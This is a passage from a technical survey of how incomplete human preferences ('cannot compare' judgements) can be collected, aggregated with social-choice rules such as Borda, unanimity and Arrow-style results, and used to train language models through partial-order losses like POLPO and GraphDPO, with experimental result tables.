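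Allowing annotators to answer "cannot compare" can make cycles much less common. With four responses, an annotator who picks at random among "first", "second" and "cannot compare" produces a cycle 26% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one who picks at random between "first" and "second".

One remedy is to report coverage (the share of pairs the annotator ranks) alongside the cycle rate. Liu and colleagues do this, and their models ranked about 92% of pairs. An annotator who declined on 8% of pairs and guessed on the rest would produce cycles about 53% of the time, so the models' rates of 5% to 9% reflect real consistency. Annotators with different coverage should each be compared with random guessing at their own coverage.

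Developers can test abstentions with check pairs, in which one response contains an obvious error. An annotator who always abstains fails these checks. For a deployed system, it also matters how often the remaining comparisons narrow the shortlist to one response.

The objection also applies to scalar reward models. Their rankings are always transitive, even if the annotators chose at random, so their consistency is no evidence of good judgement either.

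### Can language models do the checking?

Partial-order tests in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* suggest that it is risky for a developer to have a language model check the answers. Hosseini and colleagues generated sets of 50, 80 or 150 comparisons among 100 items, all consistent with a hidden ranking, and asked models whether one item was preferred to another. They asked 30 questions that a chain of comparisons settled and 30 for which no such chain existed, with and without a "not enough information to decide" option. The table gives accuracy with 150 comparisons.

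| Model | Chain of length 9, no option | Chain of length 9, with option | No chain, no option | No chain, with option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| OSS-120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

With the option to abstain, all four models recognised every incomparable pair, but a model that always abstained would do the same. Only Gemini also kept its accuracy on the pairs with a chain. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tend to stop searching too early, but they still answered every question correctly when the chain had length 3. Without the option to abstain, Gemini often chose an item even after noting that no chain existed, or assumed that the question contained a typo.

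On questions that had an answer, letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by long inputs. When two bundles of items were incomparable, the models wrote unsupported assumptions into the program and got every answer wrong. Examples and explicit instructions not to make assumptions did not reliably fix this.

All four models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better. But there is little reason to rely on any model for this step, because an ordinary graph search checks each of the 150 comparisons at most once and always finds a chain if there is one. A language model can still compare two responses or explain a contradiction to the annotator in plain words. A fixed program can then derive what the comparisons imply and check for cycles. If a model writes that program, the developer should test it on pairs with no chain, where it must return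 "incomparable".

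## How can the partial preferences of many annotators be combined?

Training data usually pool answers from many annotators, and the pooled answers can form a cycle even when each annotator's own answers are consistent. Pooling can also hide whether annotators disagree with each other or are individually undecided.

### Divided or undecided

Suppose ten annotators have to choose between A+ and B, the more helpful and the more cautious reply about a second sleeping tablet. Five pick A+ and five pick B. At least two kinds of group could give this result:

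| | Divided group | Undecided group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the annotators think | five prefer A+, five prefer B | all ten cannot compare them |
| Answers if they may decline | five for each reply | ten answers of "cannot compare" |
| People who repeat their answer when forced to choose again | all ten | about five, if they choose at random |
| A sensible policy | find out what the user prefers, or offer both replies | send either reply |

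In the divided group, sending everyone A+ gives half of them a reply they think is worse, so asking users which reply they want is worthwhile. In the undecided group, a user who shares the group's values could not say which they want, and neither reply would be a mistake.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey research on this kind of aggregation in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They explain that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but that two can be enough to identify the mix of preferences under mild conditions. If the ten undecided annotators choose at random, the chance that they all repeat their answers when asked again is 1 in 1,024. But people who would rather flip a coin often lean one way when forced to choose, so a "cannot compare" label is a more direct test.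 Both tests require the developer to record which annotator gave each answer.

### What scalar training does with disagreement

Standard training pools everyone's comparisons and fits one Bradley–Terry model to them. The fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the average share of annotators who prefer it to another candidate:

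Borda(y) = average over candidates z of P(y preferred to z).

This holds exactly if the developer knows the vote share for every pair and the model can give each response any reward. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) no longer lowers the loss, which requires the predicted and actual average vote shares of y to match:

Borda(y) = average over candidates z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

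The Borda winner can lose a direct vote against another option. Suppose six annotators care mainly about caution and rank B above A+ above A, while four care mainly about helpfulness and rank A+ above A above B. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A+ wins with 14 points to B's 12, even though six of the ten annotators prefer B to A+.

| Response | Borda score | Majority votes won against the other two |
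| --- | --- | --- |
| A+ | 70% | 1 |
| B | 60% | 2 |
| A | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks A+ first and predicts that it beats B 58% of the time, although only four of the ten annotators prefer A+ to B. A+ ranks first because all ten annotators prefer it to A. If A were not among the candidates, B would rank first. Language models often produce many near-copies of an answer, so the choice of responses to sample can affect the ranking.

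Many developers first reduce each pair's votes to a single majority label. According to the survey, training on those labels ranks responses by how many majority votes they win (the Copeland rule). This changes the winner to B.

Borda scores favor responses that most people find acceptable, which may be a reasonable compromise for a general assistant. If every annotator prefers one response to another, its Borda score is always higher, but a real reward model may not rank it higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about models that compute the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. When such a model is fitted with Bradley–Terry or many similar losses, it can rank the unanimously preferred response lower. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous one wrong.

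### Cycles and richer representations

Majority votes can also form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed in the 18th century. If annotators are split evenly between the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses vote shares like these to study what limits a reward model. To predict a two-thirds share at each step of the cycle, the model would need a reward difference of 0.69 per step, or 2.08 in total. But reward differences around a cycle always add to zero, so the best fit again gives all three responses the same reward.

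A reward model first turns a response into a list of features and then turns the features into a score. Dong and colleagues prove that its excess loss, compared with a model that knows the true vote shares, is the sum of two parts:

- The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses that people judge differently.
- The agreement cost arises because no single score per response can match the vote shares that remain visible through the features.

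In the cycle, the excess loss is at least 0.057 per pair. All of it is embedding loss if the features cannot distinguish the three responses, and agreement cost if they can. More generally, Dong and colleagues show that as features become finer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. In tests on synthetic data and on the Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

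Finer features cannot make the best possible fit worse, though, because a flexible enough scoring function could just not use the extra detail. The higher losses with many features therefore probably reflect limits in the scoring function or its training, as well as disagreement. The result still matters for partial preferences because better features alone will not remove the errors caused by cycles.

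One alternative is a maximal lottery, a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Nash learning from human feedback aims for this mixture. For the cycle, it picks each response a third of the time. But for the ten annotators, it always picks B because B wins both of its majority votes, so the other four annotators have no influence.

### Ranking only what everyone ranks

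The simplest rule for combining partial orders is unanimity, under which the group ranks one response above another only if every annotator does. The group's preferences are always transitive because each annotator's are. Preferences over gambles also stay coherent, because each annotator's preferences form a convex cone and the intersection of convex cones is a convex cone. If each annotator's preferences are represented by a set of utility functions, the rule combines those sets into one.

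But requiring unanimity quickly loses comparisons as annotators are added. If each annotator independently agrees with the usual ranking of a pair 90% of the time, all of them will agree on it 59% of the time with five annotators, 35% with ten and 12% with 20.

Real agreement is often lower. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of annotators who sided with the majority in three datasets labelled by people: 84% for summaries of Reddit posts, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 63% for MultiPref. If ten annotators each independently had an 84% chance of siding with the usual ranking, all ten would do so on only 17% of pairs. In practice the figure should be higher, because agreement is concentrated on easy pairs. The HelpSteer2 and MultiPref figures come from panels of about four people. Four people who chose at random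 would side with their own majority 69% of the time on average, so these two figures could reflect indecision as well as disagreement.

An annotator who declines to compare a pair also prevents a unanimous ranking of it. A looser rule, under which the group ranks a pair if at least one annotator does and nobody ranks it the other way, can produce a cycle. Suppose one annotator ranks only X over Y, another only Y over Z and a third only Z over X, and each answers "cannot compare" to the other two pairs. The group would then rank X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

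### Thresholds below unanimity

A developer could instead rank a pair when, say, eight of the ten annotators agree. This keeps far more comparisons, but it allows cycles once there are enough responses. A consistent annotator must reject at least one comparison in any cycle. In a cycle of k responses, average support for the comparisons is therefore at most (k − 1)/k, and a threshold above that level rules the cycle out. With ten annotators who each agree 90% of the time, this gives:

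| Annotators who must agree | Share of pairs ranked in the usual direction | Most responses with no risk of a cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35% | any number |
| 9 | 74% | 9 |
| 8 | 93% | 4 |
| 7 | 99% | 3 |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 2 |

Requiring nine of ten annotators to agree seems a good compromise for a handful of responses, but it can still fail with ten. If each annotator ranks the responses in the same circular order but starts at a different point, nine of the ten endorse each step around the circle, so the combined preferences form a cycle.

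Even without a cycle, the combined preferences may not be transitive. For example, with ten annotators and a threshold of nine, one annotator might reject X over Y and another might reject Y over Z. Both comparisons would still meet the threshold, but X over Z might have only eight supporters. To make the combined preferences transitive, the developer has to add a comparison that missed the threshold or remove one that met it.

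In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues identify cases where majority voting produces a transitive ranking. Here, the group ranks X over Y if more than half of the annotators do, so "cannot compare" counts against the ranking. The result is transitive if every set of three responses includes one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last. This must remain true however the gaps in the annotators' partial orders are filled. The condition could hold if responses differ only in the length of a warning and each annotator prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, because nobody would then rank the middle length last. It is less likely to hold when responses differ in several ways.

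### Arrow's theorem without completeness

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining complete rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- Any combination of individual rankings is allowed.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
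- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- No individual is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

The Borda rule breaks the independence condition because removing A changed the order of A+ and B. The unanimity rule meets every condition except completeness. Arrow's theorem therefore does not apply directly to incomplete preferences, as *Graph Aggregation* (2016) also notes.

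Giving up completeness helps only to a limited extent. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, assumes that individuals have complete rankings but allows the group's ranking to have gaps. With a finite number of people, Arrow's first three conditions then imply that there is an oligarchy. If all its members prefer X to Y, so does the group. If any two members strictly disagree about a pair, the group leaves it unranked.

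The proof starts with the smallest set of people, G, whose agreement always settles the group's ranking. Such a set exists because everyone together has this power. Suppose a member of G prefers X to Y, but the group considers Y at least as good as X:

1. Add a third option, W. Let everyone in G prefer X to W, but let only the members of G who do not prefer X to Y rank Y above W. Everyone else ranks W above Y.
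2. Because all of G prefers X to W, the group does too. By transitivity, it also prefers Y to W.
3. Only part of G supports Y over W, and everyone else opposes it. Another step in the proof shows that people who can win one such comparison against everyone else can win every comparison.
4. That part of G would then always settle the ranking, although G was the smallest set that could.

A fair rule should presumably treat all annotators alike, which would put everyone in the oligarchy. Weymark proves that, under a slightly stronger unanimity condition, the group must then find X at least as good as Y exactly when every individual does. A larger oligarchy therefore leaves more pairs unranked.

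Pini and colleagues let individuals have incomplete preferences as well. They assume at least two people and three options, and a group ranking in which the top options are all equally good or the bottom options are all equally good. The order of the sleeping-tablet responses has this form, because C is the only one at the bottom. Under these assumptions, the unanimity and independence conditions imply that at least one person is a "weak dictator". If this person prefers X to Y, the group never ranks Y above or equal to X.

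Their proof starts with everyone ranking option Y last, then moves Y to first place for one person at a time. The group must also rank Y at the top or bottom throughout, and at some point one pivotal person's change moves it off the bottom. Suppose this person instead ranks X over Y and Y over Z. The group's ranking of X and Y is the same as before the change, so X beats Y. Its ranking of Y and Z is the same as after the change, so Z does not beat Y. If the group ranked Z at least as high as X, Z would have to beat Y, which is a contradiction. The group therefore cannot overrule this person on X and Z. Repeating the argument with other options extends this veto to every pair.

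Under the unanimity rule, every annotator is a weak dictator, able to block a ranking but not to impose one. A single careless or malicious annotator who reverses every answer would therefore leave no pair ranked. Asking only for a set of winners doesn't avoid the problem, because Pini and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that return one. A developer can screen annotators, accept that the ranking of two responses may depend on other responses, or collect more information than rankings.

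### Weighted sums of incomplete preferences

Utilities record how strongly people prefer one option to another. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if individuals and the group all maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If the group also follows every unanimous preference, the weights can all be zero or positive.

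Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend this to incomplete preferences, with one set of utilities for each person and another for the group. If the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every individual does, each of its utilities has the form

θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + a constant,

where uᵢ is one of person i's utilities and no weight θᵢ is negative. The group ranks a pair when all these sums agree. Each person's preferences form a convex cone, and the group's cone must contain everything that the individual cones have in common. The larger the group's cone, the fewer utilities are compatible with it, and those that remain can only be sums of individual utilities. (The proof needs a technical condition, which can always be met if a finite number of utilities describes each person.)

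Suppose one annotator accepts any weight on helpfulness between 0.20 and 0.40, and another accepts any weight between 0.55 and 0.75. The theorem allows several ways of combining them:

| | Weight on helpfulness | A+ or B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator | 0.20 to 0.40 | cannot compare | B |
| Second annotator | 0.55 to 0.75 | A+ | A |
| Group, unanimity | 0.20 to 0.75 | unranked | unranked |
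| Group, equal influence | 0.375 to 0.575 | A+ | unranked |
| Group, equal influence, midpoint of each range | 0.475 | A+ | B |

If the annotators have equal influence, the group ranks A+ above B even though the first annotator cannot rank the two, because the second annotator's clear preference outweighs the first's range of doubt. The group can therefore leave fewer or more pairs unranked than its members do.

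The theorem does not determine the weights θ. Doubling an annotator's utilities leaves that person's preferences unchanged but doubles the person's influence on an unweighted sum, so the developer must decide how to put annotators' utilities on a common scale. Estimating each person's utilities also requires many answers from that person.

Choosing the midpoint of each range can also make the ranking of two options depend on people's utilities for other options. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) considers rules that must work for any individual sets of utilities. No worthwhile rule of this kind can be complete, satisfy the independence axiom for lotteries, rank two options equally when everyone is indifferent between them, and also rank each pair using only people's utilities for those two options. Picking one utility from each person's set violates the last requirement.

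Danan suggests a two-stage process. The group first ranks the pairs on which all the weighted sums agree. For the other pairs, it can compare weighted sums of each person's lowest utility for each option. The annotators' lowest values are 2.2 and 1.5 for B, and 1.4 and 2.1 for A. With equal influence, B averages 1.85 and A averages 1.75, so the group would send B if it had to choose between them. The second stage always gives an answer, but it can violate the independence axiom.

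### Several complete rankings

Developers can also keep scalar rewards and respond to disagreement by training more than one reward model. The most direct method is to train one for each group of annotators. This requires group labels, or enough answers from each person to sort people into groups. Even then, people in the same group may disagree.

Pairwise calibration doesn't require group labels. Halpern and colleagues call a weighted set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favor a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For the ten annotators split six to four, two reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each favoring the reply its side prefers, would be perfectly calibrated. A system could then show both replies, let the user choose a reward function, or pick one at random according to the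 weights.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, but a small set can come close. The number of rewards needed to keep the average squared error below ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The researchers trained reward models one at a time from Llama 3 8B, fitting each new one to the error left by the previous ones. On four datasets, sets of two to four rewards had a lower error than any single reward that always picks a winner. This comparison is fairly weak because a Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split from a single reward.

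*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims for a policy that gives each response roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, both standard RLHF and Nash learning would always give a response with 51% support over one with 49%. The paper's method estimates the shares from pairwise votes. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every other response, so its share of first places cannot exceed its lowest share in any pairwise vote. In the six-to-four example, these limits are 60% for B, 40% for A+ and 0% for A. They add up to 100%, so they must be the exact shares. Usually the votes leave a range of possible shares.

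| Method | Result | What it needs from annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | one partial order | answers from every annotator on the same pairs |
| Weighted sums | a set of group utilities | enough answers from each person to estimate utilities, and a common scale |
| One reward per group | a complete ranking for each group | group labels, or many answers per person |
| Pairwise calibration | a few weighted complete rankings | several annotators per pair, but no identities |
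| Proportional policy | one policy that mixes responses | vote shares for pairs, but no identities |

Pairwise calibration and the proportional policy both assume that every annotator has a complete ranking without ties. If ten undecided annotators were forced to choose and split 5–5, both methods would model them as two camps. Sending A+ half the time would do no harm, since these annotators accept either reply. But a system that presented the replies as competing viewpoints would be describing a disagreement that does not exist. To avoid this, a calibrated set would also have to match the share of annotators who answer "cannot compare", and some of its members would have to be partial orders.

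## How can a language model be trained on a partial order?

A partial order doesn't give every response a score, as RLHF requires, or every pair a winner, as DPO requires. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), which trains a language model directly on a partial order. The order comes from automatic checks, such as the tests a program has to pass, rather than from annotators.

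### Several checks, one reward

Suppose a language model writes three programs for the same task, and a computer runs each of them on three tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pass | pass | fail | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | fail | fail | pass | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | pass | fail | fail | 0 | 1/3 |

Each program's results form a vector, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail: (1, 1, 0) for program 1, (0, 0, 1) for program 2 and (1, 0, 0) for program 3. Program 1 dominates program 3 because it passes every test that program 3 passes and one more. Program 2 is unranked against both because it passes the third test, which they fail, and fails the first, which they pass.

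Developers usually reduce such results to one reward. An all-pass reward gives all three programs 0, so it does not reward the improvement from program 3 to program 1. A pass-rate reward ranks program 1 above program 3, but it also ranks program 1 above program 2, which the tests do not establish. Treating both unranked pairs as ties would make programs 1 and 3 equal too, as in the small-improvement test.

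In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. With an all-pass reward, this happens whenever every program fails at least one test.

### Adding up the rankings that fit

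POLPO scores each response in the same way as DPO, with s(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)). The Plackett–Luce model then turns the scores into a probability for every complete ranking. Each response has a weight w = e^s. The model fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. For example,

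P(1, 2, 3) = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × w₂ / (w₂ + w₃).

The tests establish only that program 1 is better than program 3. Three of the six complete rankings fit this comparison, and these are its linear extensions. If programs 1 and 3 have weights of 3 and 1, their probabilities are:

| Ranking, best first | Program 2 has weight 2 | Program 2 has weight 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 33.3% | 11.9% |
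| 1, 3, 2 | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| Total | 75% | 75% |

The total is always w₁ / (w₁ + w₃), the Bradley–Terry probability that program 1 beats program 3. Changing program 2's weight moves probability between the three rankings but doesn't affect their sum. The Plackett–Luce model can be described as a race in which each program's finishing time is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with rate equal to its weight, so heavier programs tend to finish sooner. Program 2's time doesn't affect whether program 1 finishes before program 3.

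For any partial order, POLPO minimises

loss = −log(sum of the probabilities of all its linear extensions).

If there are no comparisons, every ranking fits and the loss is zero. A single comparison gives the DPO loss. With several comparisons, the loss accounts for the responses they share. For example, if one correct program is preferred to two incorrect ones and all three have equal scores, the correct program comes first with probability 1/3. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities would treat the comparisons as independent and give 1/4.

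POLPO can use one score per response because it never has to predict that a pair is unranked. Scores that follow any linear extension of the partial order satisfy every comparison in it. The trained model therefore does not represent which pairs were unranked.

The scores of unranked responses can also move apart during training. For the sleeping-tablet responses A, A+, B and C, three complete rankings fit the dominance comparisons. If all four scores start equal, the loss pushes them in these proportions:

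| Response | Responses it beats | Initial push on its score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A+ | A and C | +0.64 |
| B | C | +0.36 |
| A | C | +0.08 |
| C | none | −1.08 |

No comparison ranks A+ above B, but training reinforces A+ more strongly because it is preferred to more of the sampled responses. If the sample instead included several worse versions of B, training would favour B.

### GraphDPO

Earlier in 2026, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, proposed GraphDPO, which has a simpler loss. It compares each response that beats at least one other with all the responses it beats:

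loss for response i = −log( e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + the sum of e^(sⱼ) over every j that i beats) ).

The total loss is the average of these terms. As in POLPO, unranked pairs contribute nothing directly, but GraphDPO treats each winner separately. If two correct programs both beat an incorrect one and all scores are equal, GraphDPO has two terms, each with a probability of 1/2. POLPO has a single term, with a probability of 1/3 that the incorrect program comes last.

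GraphDPO works with any partial order, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on rankings with ties. They grouped responses into layers by correctness or by the share of tests passed, so incomparable programs with the same pass rate shared a layer. This grouping would still rank program 1 above program 2. With eight responses per prompt, GraphDPO scored 92.4% on GSM8K and 87.4% on MATH-500, two sets of mathematics problems, and 72.9% on the programming benchmark APPS. The best competing methods scored 91.3%, 85.4% and 69.0%. These results suggest that leaving tied responses unordered helps. Liu and colleagues did not test responses with conflicting strengths or human preferences, which they leave to future work.

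### A controlled test of POLPO

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on a programming exercise called FizzBuzz. A correct program replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The policy was a small table of probabilities, not a language model. It filled in three branches of a fixed program by choosing a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three outputs for each branch. Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate check.

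Only 2 of about 5.5 million possible programs pass all 60 checks. The researchers also used the divisor pairs 3 and 7, and 3 and 11, and ran each method five times on each pair. Each run could sample up to 512,000 programs. The table shows how many runs reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program.

| Training signal | 3 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 3 and 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POLPO, using dominance | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
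| POLPO's loss, but ranking by pass rate | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

POLPO needed about 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. The all-pass reward fails because the policy has almost no chance of finding a correct program to learn from. A sample of 512,000 random programs has only about a 17% chance of including one. With divisors limited to 15 or less, the all-pass reward succeeded in all five runs on the original exercise, but it needed about 131,000 programs, compared with 82,000 for POLPO.

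The pass-rate reward fails because it can give a higher score to a program that lacks a necessary branch. With divisors 3 and 11, only the number 33 requires "FizzBuzz". A program that checks for multiples of 3 and then of 11 gets only 33 wrong, so it passes 59 of the 60 checks. Another program handles 33 and the other multiples of 3 correctly but ignores 11, and passes 56. A pass-rate reward scores the first program higher, even though only the second has the branch for 33. Dominance leaves the two unranked, so the second isn't penalised relative to the first. After 153,600 programs, the policies trained on pass rates passed 98% of checks on average but got 33 right only 0.03% of the time. Policies trained with POLPO got it right 99.3% of the time.

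### Results with language models

The researchers then trained small Qwen models on programming and on prompts with several checkable instructions, for example about format or length. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed every check. "DPO on pairs" applies the ordinary DPO loss to each pair in which one response dominates the other.

| Test | Runs | Before training | GRPO, all-pass | GRPO, pass rate | GraphDPO | DPO on pairs | POLPO |
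| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP (short Python problems), 0.6B model | 3 | 30.0 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| MBPP, 4B model | 3 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 1 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval with extra tests, after training on AceCode | 1 | 65.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| MBPP with extra tests, after training on AceCode | 1 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 64.3 |
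| IFM5 (one to five instructions) | 3 | 27.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF (instructions at four levels of difficulty) | 3 | 57.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| MathIF (mathematics with added instructions), with reasoning | 1 | 6.2 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 33.8 |

POLPO has the highest score in every row, but some of the leads are small. On HumanEval, its lead is 3 problems out of 164. On APPS, REINFORCE++, another method with an all-pass reward, reached 24.3% and narrowed the gap to 1.6 points, though each method was run only once. On IFM5, ordinary DPO on the same comparisons did almost as well as POLPO, so most of the gain there seems to come from using dominance rather than adding up rankings. But on the programming tests, DPO on pairs did no better than scalar rewards.

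It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from leaving pairs unranked. In most groups of responses, the checks produced either no differences or a ranking with ties, so dominance and pass rate gave exactly the same comparisons. On MBPP, at most about 7% of the smaller model's groups and 2% of the larger model's contained a real conflict alongside a dominance comparison. The share was 14% to 23% on APPS and AceCode.

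Yamashita and colleagues also trained on MBPP with POLPO's loss but ranked the programs by pass rate. This version scored 42.0% with the smaller model and 67.4% with the larger, compared with 44.7% and 67.9% for POLPO. The smaller model's 2.7-point gain is surprisingly large for a change that affects so few groups, and part of it may be chance because each version was run only three times. Using the dominance comparisons in a GRPO update did not help (40.5% and 66.2%), though the researchers did not tune the learning rate for that version. The FizzBuzz experiment is therefore better evidence for leaving pairs unranked than the language-model results.

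### From automatic checks to people

In all these experiments, the goal is a response that passes every check, so training can remove conflicts between checks. On MulDimIF, the share of groups with a real conflict fell from 31% before training to 0.5% afterwards. Helpfulness and caution, however, may conflict even in the best possible replies. Suppose POLPO has made the dominated replies so rare that the model samples only A+ and B. No comparisons are then left, so the loss is zero and training stops. How often the model gives each reply will depend on the original model and on which worse replies it happened to sample earlier. Nobody will have chosen that balance, though this may be harmless if users really cannot rank the two replies.

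Human "cannot compare" labels would also add little, because POLPO treats these pairs exactly like pairs that nobody asked about. If each prompt has only two responses, POLPO becomes ordinary DPO with the "cannot compare" pairs removed, and according to Drago and colleagues, practical methods already tend to discard such pairs. The new loss can therefore make a difference only with three or more responses per prompt. Even then, it does not use the label's information about conflicting values. Using that information requires a model that predicts incomparability, such as the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model.

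Some developers collect several responses per prompt but may require a complete ranking. In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, annotators first score each response, then compare those with equal scores, marking one as better or both as the same. They must then turn these judgements into a complete ranking, such as A > C > B = D > E, and resolve any contradictions. A developer could instead add a "cannot compare" label, skip the final ranking, and train on the comparisons.

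A brief search found no experiment that trains a language model on people's "cannot compare" labels. A useful experiment would let one group decline to compare and require the other to choose, as in the first kidney study, then train a model on each group's labels. This would show whether forced answers make the model worse, and by whose standards.

### Training for several objectives

Another approach keeps conflicting values separate by giving each response a vector of rewards, one for each objective. Annotators can rate responses on each objective directly, or a model can infer the rewards from comparisons that allow the answer "incomparable", as Drago and colleagues propose. The aim is then to find the undominated policies, judged by their average reward on each objective.

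The standard technique is to choose a weight for each objective and train a policy on the weighted sum, then repeat this with other weights. For A+ and B, with scores of (4, 2) and (1, 3) and a weight of w on helpfulness, A+ is worth 4w − 1 more than B. Suppose the original model sends each reply half the time and the penalty for drifting from it has β = 1. The best policy then sends A+ with probability σ(4w − 1):

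| Weight on helpfulness | A+ sent | Average helpfulness | Average caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 95% | 3.9 | 2.0 |

None of these policies dominates another. No weighting of the two criteria selects response D, which scores (2, 2.3). This matters little for policies, because a policy that sends A+ and B equally often averages 2.5 on both criteria, higher than D on each.

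Training a separate model for each set of weights is expensive, so it would be convenient if one model could cover them all. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, propose a version of DPO for this purpose. For each criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, annotators' ratings give a target distribution over the candidate responses. Training draws random weights λ, mixes the targets as

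p(y) = λ₁p₁(y) + λ₂p₂(y) + …,

and moves the model towards the mixture. On average over six benchmarks, Llama 3 8B scored 63.3% with this method and 58.4% with ordinary DPO.

Sun and colleagues say that changing the weights on the criteria after training adjusts the model's behaviour without retraining. This does not follow from their loss, because the model never receives those weights as an input. The loss is also linear in the mixed target, so training on many random weights has the same optimum as training on their average. Training therefore produces one compromise between the criteria, not a range of them. The benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so they are a poor measure of trade-offs between the criteria. For example, training only on helpfulness and training only on honesty gave the same average score, 45.6%.

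### Who picks the policy?

Someone still has to choose one policy from the undominated set. If developers do this by fixing weights on the rewards, they are using a scalar reward again. But keeping the rewards as a vector lets them see how much each choice sacrifices on each reward before they commit to it, and make different choices for different users.

Developers can also choose among finished models. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) gives a method for finding the undominated models from human votes on one objective at a time. For each objective, the method estimates how often a model beats a randomly chosen opponent. It classifies a model as undominated or rejects it once the evidence is strong enough, and uses the remaining votes on the unclear cases. On public votes about code, mathematics and instruction following, three models were undominated.

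Shan and colleagues reject a model only if another is strictly better on every objective, because someone who cares about only one objective may find two models tied on it and should then be free to choose by price or availability. This works for ties, but price is a poor way to settle a conflict between helpfulness and caution, because that choice affects the advice people get.

Users could make that choice themselves, for example by setting a weight or comparing a few pairs of sample replies, but they may not be able to rank A+ and B either. A model could instead offer several replies. Yamashita and colleagues mention Vector Policy Optimization, which trains a model to produce a set of replies that each suit a different trade-off. The user would then choose between actual replies, which is probably easier than choosing an abstract weight.

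## Which computations are feasible, and at what scale?

POLPO's loss adds up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit a partial order, and eight responses can be ranked in 40,320 ways. Complexity theorists classify this computation as hard, along with several others that use partial preferences. Their results describe how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem in the worst case, but a training method often compares only 8 or 16 responses at a time.

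| Computation | In general | What decides the cost in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find what comparisons between texts imply | easy | almost nothing, since a graph search is enough |
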